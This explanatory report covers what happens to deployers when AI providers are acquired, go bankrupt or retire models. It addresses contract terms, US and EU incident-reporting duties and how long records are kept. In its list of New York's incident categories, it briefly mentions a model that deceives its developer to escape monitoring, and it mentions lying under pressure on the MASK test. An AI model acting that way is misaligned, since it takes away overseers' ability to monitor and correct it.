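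A score of zero means the company published no adequate evidence, so Inflection may have protected its weights without describing how. The scoring could also have been too generous. Only Inflection and Google earned the point for empowering a trust and safety team, but Wang and colleagues accepted documents from 2023 onwards, so a company could earn that point with a page written by people who had since left.

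The Seoul promise is easier to check because it required each company to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, not including Inflection. Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* describes monitoring models after launch and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, but METR does not count it.

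Inflection could also keep some of its White House promises without doing anything, because they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and a company that has lost most of its researchers may never build one. Its former staff came under Microsoft's White House commitments, on which Microsoft scored 73%, but anyone still using Pi was relying on Inflection. After a deal like this, a deployer should ask the old company who is now responsible for each safety task, and assume that any task without a named person has stopped.

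### xAI's safety framework after SpaceX bought it

Elon Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that SpaceX, his rocket company, had acquired his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. According to Berg (2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*), the aim was to launch data centres into space. xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*), and its legal pages now use that name.

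xAI's latest published safety framework appears to be the one that took effect on 30 June, almost five months after the merger (xAI, 2026). It names xAI LLC as the responsible company and does not mention SpaceX. The last version before the merger, dated 30 December, was more specific in some ways and weaker in others (xAI, 2025).

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
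| Lying under pressure | The model must do so in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK | No figure |
| Public tests | Names several | Names none |
| Decision to release | Benefits may outweigh the risks that a test shows | Only if xAI judges the risks acceptable |
| Help with cyberattacks | Below a human professional, so ordinary refusals are enough | Models can already help attackers, so it adds filters and monitoring |
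| Protection of weights | Against a "motivated non-state actor" | Security goal also covers insiders and state-sponsored thieves |
| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year |

The old limits were lenient. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would have passed, as would one that answered 49 of 1,000 restricted questions. An outsider could have checked the first limit by running MASK, but nobody outside the company can check whether it found a risk "acceptable". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments across the industry so vague that it was hard to tell whether anyone had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

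The merger may not have caused the changes, since new laws explain them at least as well. xAI published an earlier version under another title in August 2025 and revised it in December to say that it complied with California's SB 53. The June version takes its terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it took effect a month before EU regulators were due to gain enforcement powers over such models. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. The June document includes no reason for dropping the figures.

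SpaceX also acquired xAI's legal problems. On 23 January, ten days before the merger, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI stop Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent. *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. Ten months later, Virginia and Oregon filed lawsuits that named SpaceX as a defendant. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that both states want damages and stronger safeguards, and that Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation.

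xAI launched the image generator in December 2025, before SpaceX owned it. A parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's conduct just because it holds the shares, so the states may have to show what SpaceX itself did or failed to do. Neither framework would help them much, since both concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The people who would have to carry out the framework matter as much as its wording. Safety groups raised this concern in a letter to SpaceX's investors. According to the advocacy group Encode, the letter cited a *Washington Post* report that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety in January. If the insurer's assistant ran on Grok, the insurer should have asked in February how many people would work on safety after the merger, and kept a copy of the December framework to compare with the next one.

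### How Windsurf lost Claude before any sale

A planned acquisition can also disrupt a service, even if the deal never closes. Windsurf made a programming tool that let users choose between models from several companies. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI would buy it for $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive.

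Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply its models to OpenAI. He said a shortage of computing power also played a part. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that neither company had confirmed the purchase at the time and that, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent.

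Windsurf's free and trial users lost all direct access to the affected Claude models. Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to steer demand away from those models, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that Windsurf had also not received direct access to Claude 4 at launch, though several competing tools seemed to have it. Customers could still use Claude Sonnet 4 by entering a key from their own Anthropic account.

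OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025. Google then paid a reported $2.4 billion for a licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Days later another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf and announced that Claude, which users had lost because of OpenAI's planned purchase, was available again. Windsurf had gone through two of the three forms of deal within a week.

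Anthropic had an understandable commercial reason, since it was short of capacity and did not want to supply a competitor. But the same decision could affect an insurer that buys its assistant from a small vendor. If the assistant ran on Claude and OpenAI made an offer for the vendor, the insurer might have less than a week to move to another model. It would need the tested fallback it keeps for a forced withdrawal. Its own account with the model's provider would also help, as Windsurf's customers found.

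A change in who owns the deployer can have the same result. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not sell its models, such as China. An insurer should therefore check its model contracts before it agrees to be sold.

### When a public promise binds the new owner

A contract binds whoever buys the provider or takes over the contract. Regulators usually write their orders to cover successors. Public promises are harder to enforce, and the best-known official statement about them concerns privacy.

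In 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, which had promised its users more privacy than Facebook did. That April Jessica Rich, who ran consumer protection at the FTC, told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp had to keep its promises after the sale, and that breaking them could be a deceptive or unfair practice. WhatsApp would need users' express consent to use data it had already collected in a way that broke those promises. For data it collected later, she recommended letting users opt out, or at least making clear that they could stop using the service.

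WhatsApp kept its policy for about two years. In August 2016 it announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising. The following year, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million because the company had incorrectly told it during the merger review that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. The fine was not for breaking the promise to users. A statement made to a regulator reviewing a deal can therefore be easier to enforce than one made to the public.

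The letter's reasoning applies to some safety promises better than others. If a buyer dismissed the people who monitor for self-harm but left up the web page describing their work, the FTC would have a straightforward case. The same would be true if the buyer trained a model on old conversations that the previous owner had promised not to use, because users relied on that promise when they shared them.

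The letter is less help when a buyer openly drops a promise about the future, such as one to test every model for self-harm risks, because nothing is being held for users the way WhatsApp held their messages. By analogy, the buyer should still give clear notice and a chance to leave. That helps the insurer if it has a tested alternative, but does little for a member in distress, who has never heard of the provider.

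The letter also states the view of an FTC official, and no court has tested it on this point. The Virginia case against SpaceX may become a better guide. The state's attorney general alleges that xAI and X repeatedly and falsely told consumers that the companies were protecting them from abuse. If Virginia wins on that claim, it will have shown that consumer law covers statements about an AI product's safeguards, and a court may also have to decide whether the buyer is liable for statements made before the sale.

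### Who is the responsible developer after a transfer

Safety laws impose duties directly instead of relying on a company's promises, but they have to identify who owes those duties. California's SB 53 applies to a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties, including publishing a framework, apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares its owner. A small developer can therefore become subject to the heavier duties because a large company has bought it.

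In a share purchase, the company that trained the model still exists and still owes the duty. An asset sale may leave a gap. A buyer that takes over finished weights and does little further training has not trained a frontier model itself, so on a literal reading the law may not cover it. The seller did train the model but no longer has it. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, so the state will have regular chances to close the gap. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

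Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient became the responsible developer. That rule works well for a complete sale but would not cover a licence-and-hire deal, in which the old company keeps its rights. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the state would bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and anyone relying on the transfer rule should first check that it is still in the amended text.

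Article 25 of the EU AI Act looks at what a company does with a system instead of who owns it. It covers high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used to set health insurance prices. Another company takes over the original provider's duties if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
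- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A buyer that rebrands a high-risk product after an asset sale would become its provider. A European insurer that put its own name on a vendor's pricing tool might too. The original provider then stops being responsible for that system, but must normally cooperate and hand over the information the new provider needs. A chat assistant that only explains members' cover would probably not count as high-risk. The model inside it comes under separate rules, and EU guidance generally treats a company that modifies such a model as the new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

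### Governance meant to outlast a change of control

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to put safety decisions out of reach of ordinary shareholders. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission as well as profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. To win the acceptance of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI gave them several undertakings:

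- A safety committee of the non-profit can order the business to hold back a model.
- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These undertakings are stronger than commitments in a blog post because a state official can enforce them, and a buyer could not take control of the business without dealing with the foundation. But the attorneys general could agree to change the terms, and because both offices are elected, a successor may have less interest in enforcing them. Customers have no right to enforce the undertakings themselves. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the arrangement began, so the same people could face pressure from both organizations.

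Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the arrangement in the company's October filing to go public. The trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company.

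A merger normally needs approval from both the directors and the shareholders. The founders' share presumably counts in such a vote. If so, a buyer would have to persuade the founders as well as a board that the trust mostly chose, which would make a hostile takeover of Anthropic nearly impossible.

Anthropic's arrangement can also change. The trust's power has no end date, but when Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. If the founders and directors approved a sale, the buyer would own the shares and could choose the board, so the trust would protect nothing unless the deal preserved it.

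Both structures influence who makes decisions but don't settle what those people decide. A board that cares deeply about safety may still retire the insurer's model on 60 days' notice or replace a filter that the insurer has tuned its thresholds to, so the insurer needs a contract that covers such changes.

### Contract terms to ask for

Many contracts forbid either side to transfer the agreement without consent. That gives no protection when a buyer purchases the provider's shares, because the contract stays with the same company. The insurer needs a separate clause on change of control, and the definition should include:

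- a purchase of more than half the votes, or of the power to appoint most of the directors
- a sale of the model or of the business that runs it
- a licence of the model combined with the departure of, say, a quarter of the technical staff within 90 days

A lawyer who copies a standard clause will probably leave out the last item, and the clause would then not cover a deal like Google's or Microsoft's.

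Customers should first ask for the right to be notified of an acquisition. A provider is unlikely to agree to warn them before it announces a deal, because companies keep negotiations secret and may be legally required to. It could agree to tell them on the day of the announcement and at least 60 days before closing, and to name the person who will be responsible for safety afterwards. An insurer that buys from a small vendor should also require the vendor to report within one working day if its model supplier restricts its access or threatens to, a term that would have helped Windsurf's customers.

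The second is a freeze on safety changes for a fixed period after closing, perhaps 180 days. It should list what must stay the same, such as the model snapshot, the filters and their thresholds, the monitoring, the incident contact and how long the provider keeps logs. The provider needs an exception for legal orders and urgent security fixes, but should describe each change within 24 hours. The insurer should also be able to accept an improvement before the freeze ends, once it has tested the change. With 180 days, the insurer could observe the new owner for four months and still have 60 days to move to another model.

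The freeze gives the insurer time, and a right to leave lets it use that time. The insurer should be able to end the contract without a fee at any time in the first year after closing, get back the fees it has prepaid for unused months, and keep the service at the old price for up to six months while it migrates. If it had paid $240,000 for the year and left after four months, it would recover $160,000, less the fees for any months it used while migrating. It should not have to prove that the service has become less safe, because members might come to harm before it could prove that a filter had got worse.

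The insurer should also attach dated copies of the provider's safety framework and retirement policy to the contract, and state that both bind any successor, because standard terms such as Anthropic's don't include them. To keep a particular test limit, like the 1-in-20 figure that xAI dropped, the insurer should write the number into the contract itself.

A vendor with 20 employees may accept all of this to win the insurer's business. A frontier provider with thousands of customers will probably refuse most of it, since a freeze for one customer could oblige it to keep an old filter running for that customer alone. If it does refuse, the insurer can pay monthly instead of yearly, so that leaving costs little. Without needing anyone's agreement, the insurer can also run its 1,000 safety cases on the day of the announcement and again in the week after closing.

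## Handling an incident after the model or provider is gone

Harm from an AI system may be discovered long after the conversation that caused it. A member may take weeks to complain, or a relative may find the conversation on a phone months later. By then the provider may have retired the model, closed or been acquired, and the insurer has to investigate with whatever it kept.

### What an investigator needs

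To find out what produced an answer, an investigator needs the exact model snapshot, its settings, the written instructions and filter versions in use that day, and the conversation log. The investigator may also have questions that only someone at the provider can answer, such as whether its engineers changed a filter that week.

| Evidence | After a retirement | After an insolvency | After a sale |
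|---|---|---|---|
| A snapshot that still answers | Gone, unless a reseller still runs it | Gone once the service closes | Remains until the buyer retires it |
| Settings and written instructions | Remain if the insurer saved them | Same | Same |
| History of the provider's filters | Provider may have it | May disappear with the staff | Buyer has it only if the seller kept it |
| Insurer's own logs | Remain | Remain | Remain |
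| Provider's logs | Deleted on the usual date | May pass to a buyer or disappear | Pass to the buyer |
| Someone who can answer questions | Still there, but working on newer models | A trustee may hold the files without understanding them | May not have moved to the buyer |

The log should record what wrote each message. If an error handler wrote a message, as in the silent failures Kim found, the fault may lie in the insurer's own code.

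The model name in a log is also only the provider's claim about which model answered. Kim cites research showing that customers often cannot verify this claim, and describes a test for checking it. The tester asks trivial questions many times and compares how often each one-word answer comes up, since the pattern differs between models. The test can't be run after the model is retired, but if the insurer had run it every week and saved the results, it could later show that the model had not noticeably changed between its safety tests and the incident.

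### A complaint that arrives 90 days later

Suppose the assistant gives a member a harmful answer in early March, just after the provider announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. The provider retires the model in early May, and the member's sister complains in early June, 90 days after the conversation. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, it will have deleted its copy two months before the complaint.

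The insurer should first protect the members who are using the assistant now. It can send the stored conversation to the replacement model 50 times and have a nurse read the replies. If the replacement makes the same mistake even once, fixing that is more urgent than explaining what happened in March.

The insurer's records can then show much of what happened. The transcript contains the member's words and the reply. The dated instructions show whether the model was instructed to give a crisis line number, and the handoff log shows whether the software alerted a nurse. If the model wrote the correct label but no alert went out, the insurer has found the fault without needing access to the model.

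The records can also help the insurer find other members who may have been harmed. The old model handled 600,000 conversations in its last 60 days, about 600 of them with a member at risk. If it missed this member's distress, it probably failed to flag others. The insurer could have a current model search all 600,000 conversations for similar remarks and give the results to nurses, who could read 600 conversations in 100 hours at ten minutes each. The search should also cover the weeks before March, as far back as the insurer's logs go.

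The migration tests also become evidence. During the notice period, a careful insurer will have run the old model twice on its 1,000 safety cases and saved every answer. If the model handled similar remarks correctly both times, the harmful answer may have been a rare lapse. If it failed them, the insurer had evidence of the weakness in the spring, and the family's lawyer will ask how the insurer responded.

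The insurer can't find out how often the old model would have given that answer, because the log holds only one of the many replies the model might have written. It also can't test whether a different instruction would have prevented the harm. If the provider kept no history of its filters, nobody can tell whether one had changed. The incident report should list these as open questions, so that later readers don't mistake the most plausible explanation for an established one.

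### What a preserved model would add

The provider could answer some of those questions if it had kept the weights, as Anthropic promises to do. Its staff could load the model and send it the stored conversation 300 times. If 45 of the replies were harmful, the model had a serious weakness with this kind of message. If none were, the rate of harmful replies was probably below 1%, by the rule of three. The staff could then change one sentence of the instructions and repeat the test.

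The test would be only as accurate as the reconstruction, for which the provider would also need the old settings and filters and the software that ran the model. The result would help explain the failure but wouldn't identify anyone else who was harmed. The insurer's logs are much more useful for that.

A customer usually has no right to such a test. If the model is still available through a reseller, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 is on Bedrock until April 2027, the insurer can run the test itself. Otherwise the provider has to agree to it, and a provider that may be partly to blame has a reason to refuse.

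### Retired models as evidence in court

No published court order seems to require a provider to preserve a retired model as evidence. In the United States, the general rules could support one. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information, and a federal judge can penalise it if it fails to do so and the resulting loss harms the other side. The federal rules also let a party to a lawsuit demand to test or sample electronic material held by an outsider. If the family sued the insurer, either side could try to use that rule to have the provider run the old model. The provider would probably object to the cost and to exposing trade secrets, and no one knows how a judge would rule.

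The best-known AI dispute over preservation is about chat logs. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, and the obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. A judge willing to order a company to keep millions of conversations might also order it to keep one set of model weights, which raises fewer privacy problems and needs far less explanation to users.

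EU regulators have a more direct power under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which lets the EU's AI Office order a company to give it access to an AI system and to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance. Nobody has tested whether "data" includes model weights. The power also applies mainly when the same company made both the model and the product, so it would be more useful against a company like Character.AI than against an insurer that rents its model.

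Preserving a model as evidence can conflict with other remedies. If a regulator orders a company to destroy a model because it was trained on children's data, evidence that injured users might need is lost too. The order could instead require the company to take the model out of use immediately but keep one sealed copy until the lawsuits end.

### Reporting duties and their deadlines

The two main US laws on incident reporting would almost certainly not cover the insurer's case. California's SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the danger is imminent, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

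From 1 January 2027, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A 90-day delay before anyone complains therefore doesn't put the developer in breach, but a detailed letter from a customer could start the 72 hours.

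Both laws define an incident narrowly. New York's definition covers these events:

- theft, alteration or unauthorised use of the weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

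California's law also covers catastrophic harm and injuries from loss of control, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A model's failure to detect one member's hint of suicide fits none of these categories, even if the member dies.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers a narrower range of products, because it applies only to high-risk systems, but a broader range of harm, because harm to one person is enough. A company must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If it doesn't yet have the full facts, it can file an incomplete report first.

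Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the European Commission's draft guidance, which includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. In one example, a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk and staff miss a condition as a result. Serious harm includes a stay in hospital or a serious psychological condition. A missed sign of self-harm could therefore qualify if the assistant were a high-risk system, but an assistant that only explains members' cover probably isn't one.

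On paper, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, in line with the date given in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the act, but not Article 73. It did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those apply, it is hard to see which incidents a company would have to report. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the duties for high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include pricing health insurance. A cautious company would have its reporting procedure ready now and expect the duty to matter from December 2027.

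| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Would one harmed member count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer of the frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer of the frontier model | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Company that supplies the high-risk system | 15, ten or two days | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the harm is serious |
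| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Possibly |

The last row shows the European duty that applies directly to the largest model makers. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that they must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which has published a template for these reports, and that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

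Article 73 may require less reporting from European financial companies. If another EU law with equivalent reporting rules already covers a system's supplier, Article 73 requires a report only about breaches of fundamental rights. According to Freshfields, the draft treats DORA as such a law. But DORA covers technology failures, and a harmful answer from a system that is running normally may not count as one. A European insurer could find that neither law clearly requires it to report a member's injury.

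### Who reports when the provider no longer exists

The California and New York laws require developers to report incidents involving their frontier models, with no exception for retired ones. A developer in Chapter 11 must still report, but nobody has to once it has closed for good. Both states let any member of the public report an incident, so the insurer can file a report itself, but the state offices don't have to read it.

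A sale is less likely to leave a gap in New York. The governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It drops the earlier rule that made whoever received a model the responsible developer. But a large developer must renew its disclosure statement with the state, including the names of three contacts, whenever ownership of a model is transferred. The state will therefore know whom to call, although it won't publish the contacts' details.

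The EU act does cover the case of a missing supplier. It defines the "provider" as the company that puts an AI system into service under its own name. If the insurer built the assistant itself, it is the provider and would have to report the incident even though the model's maker had vanished. If the insurer bought the assistant from a small vendor, it would be the deployer. It would have to inform the vendor immediately, which the draft guidance takes to mean within 24 hours, and then any importer or distributor and the relevant market authorities. If the vendor didn't answer within 24 hours, its duties to report and investigate would pass to the insurer. The act required the Commission to issue this guidance by August 2025. The Commission published the draft that September, and no final version appears to have followed.

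Anyone who has to report an incident should preserve the evidence. Under Article 73, the supplier must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later study of the causes. The draft's examples of risky changes include replacing a component involved in the incident, overwriting data and modifying logs. A scheduled retirement replaces the most important component, on a date the insurer doesn't control. An insurer that learns of a serious incident during the notice period should tell the authority the retirement date at once, and run the stored conversation through the old model while that model is still available.

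### Documents from a bankrupt company

Article 18 of the EU AI Act is one of the few AI rules that cover bankruptcy. The supplier of a high-risk system must keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after it puts the system on the market, including the technical documentation, quality management records and the declaration that the system complies with EU law. Each EU country must set conditions for keeping those documents available if a supplier established there, or a foreign supplier's representative there, goes bankrupt or stops trading. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

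Ten years is much longer than the 16 months a typical model lasts, so most of the documents will describe systems whose models nobody can run. This makes the documents more important than they would be for an ordinary machine.

Article 18 doesn't require anyone to keep the weights, users' conversations or a working copy of the system. The documents are for the authorities, and the article gives customers no right to see them. Each country sets its own conditions, so the arrangements may vary. The article doesn't require a supplier to set money aside for them. Logs from high-risk systems have a much shorter minimum retention period of six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. That would have covered the complaint made after 90 days, but not one made after a year.

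Under the weaker rule in New York's act, a developer that redacts part of a published safety document must keep the full text for five years, but the act doesn't specify who keeps it if the developer fails. While the provider is still in business, the insurer should save every document it is entitled to. If the provider has already filed for bankruptcy, the insurer can write to the trustee, name the records it may need and ask for notice before anyone deletes them.

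### Second Sight and other orphaned products

The case of Second Sight, an American maker of retinal implants, shows what can happen to users who can't switch to another product. Its Argus II gave some blind people crude vision by sending signals from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes in the eye. The company stopped making it in 2019, laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly closed, and merged with a drug-delivery company in 2022.

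Strickland and Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2022 that more than 350 people had the company's implants. The devices didn't all stop at once, but users could no longer count on repairs or upgrades. One man broke the processor he wore and had to find a replacement through his own contacts. Another needed a brain scan, and his doctors wanted information about the implant before using an MRI machine. He couldn't get an answer from the company, so he had a different kind of scan.

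His case shows that a product can keep working and still become less safe because nobody is left to answer questions about it. A deployer running downloaded weights from a company that has shut down is in a similar position, although replacing a model is far easier than replacing an implant. The closest AI equivalents to Second Sight's patients are people who own a device with a model built in, especially if they depend on the device for their health.

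### Flaws that nobody will fix

Retiring a hosted model ends users' exposure to its flaws, though a similarly trained successor may share them. A hosted model whose provider is insolvent is more dangerous, because it may stay online after the people who fixed reported bypasses of its safeguards have left.

Downloaded weights can stay in use for years after their maker stops supporting them. If someone publishes a way to bypass such a model's safeguards, every copy is vulnerable, and usually nobody can update them all or even find out who has one. A deployer can add a filter, change the model's instructions, retrain it or stop using it. The deployer should also assign an employee to watch for new flaws, since the maker won't report them. The software that runs the weights often still has active maintainers who fix ordinary security bugs, and the deployer needs to install their updates.

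People who discover a flaw need somewhere to report it. New York's act will require each frontier developer, when it releases a model, to publish a way for people to contact it, but that doesn't help once the developer has closed. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports about software whose maker doesn't respond, and usually publishes the problem after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Publication warns deployers but also informs attackers. For an abandoned model, publishing is still probably the better choice if the flaw is easy to find, because attackers would soon find it anyway.

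That system works best for ordinary bugs. A model that misses signs of distress in Spanish has no faulty line of code to correct, and a security centre may not treat the problem as a vulnerability. Whoever finds the problem could tell any companies known to sell access to the model and the site that hosts the weights, which can put a warning on the download page. The insurer should also publish an address for such reports, since a member or researcher who can't reach the model's maker will look for the company whose name is on the assistant.

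If a closed provider lets its domain name expire, a stranger may be able to register it and receive any email sent there, including reports of unfixed flaws. Software that still sends requests to the old domain could also deliver members' messages to the stranger, who could answer them. The insurer should remove the domain from its code and cancel its keys as soon as it has switched to another model.

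### How long a deployer should keep its records

An insurer that kept every conversation forever could investigate almost any complaint, but it would also hold an archive of its members' illnesses, debts and suicidal thoughts. A thief could steal the archive, a court could demand it, and a company that bought the insurer could acquire it. The schedule below is a reasonable starting point, but the insurer's lawyers should first check whether health-privacy and insurance laws require other periods.

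| Record | Keep for | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot names, settings, instructions, filter versions and code | 10 years | Almost none |
| Test cases and every model's answers to them | 10 years | Almost none if nurses wrote the cases |
| Provider's safety reports, policies, notices and emails | 10 years | Low |
| All conversations | 6 months | High |
| Conversations that the model or a nurse flagged | 3 years | Very high, but for few people |
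| A random 1% of the other conversations, with names removed | 3 years | Moderate, since details can still identify someone |
| Everything relevant to a known incident or likely lawsuit | Until the matter ends | High for the people involved |

The records in the first three rows cost little to keep, but companies forget them most easily because they don't think of last year's instructions as evidence. Ten years matches the EU's period for high-risk systems. Three years is a compromise based on the time many US states allow for an injury claim, which is often two or three years and can be longer for children.

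Under this schedule the insurer would hold about 1.9 million conversations at any time. If it kept every conversation for three years, it would hold 11 million, and a thief who copied the whole archive would get almost six times as many. But under the shorter schedule some complaints will arrive too late. A conversation in which the model missed the member's distress has no flag, so after six months the insurer will probably have deleted it. The insurer can check how many past complaints came after more than six months, and extend the period if the number is large.

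The insurer can reduce the harm the archive could cause by encrypting flagged conversations separately, letting only a few named people open them and recording each time someone does. It can also ask the provider to keep as little as its terms allow, because the provider's copy may pass to an unknown buyer in a bankruptcy sale. The insurer then holds the only copy, so it needs a backup. To show later that nobody has altered the logs, the insurer can calculate a digital fingerprint of each day's file and deposit it with an outside firm, which never sees the conversations.

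When a complaint arrives, the insurer must stop the automatic deletion of relevant records. It should save only the member's conversations, similar ones from the same period and the records of the model that produced them. Someone has to be able to do this on the day of the complaint. In the example, the conversation from early March is due for deletion in about three months, and the similar conversations from the weeks before it are due sooner.
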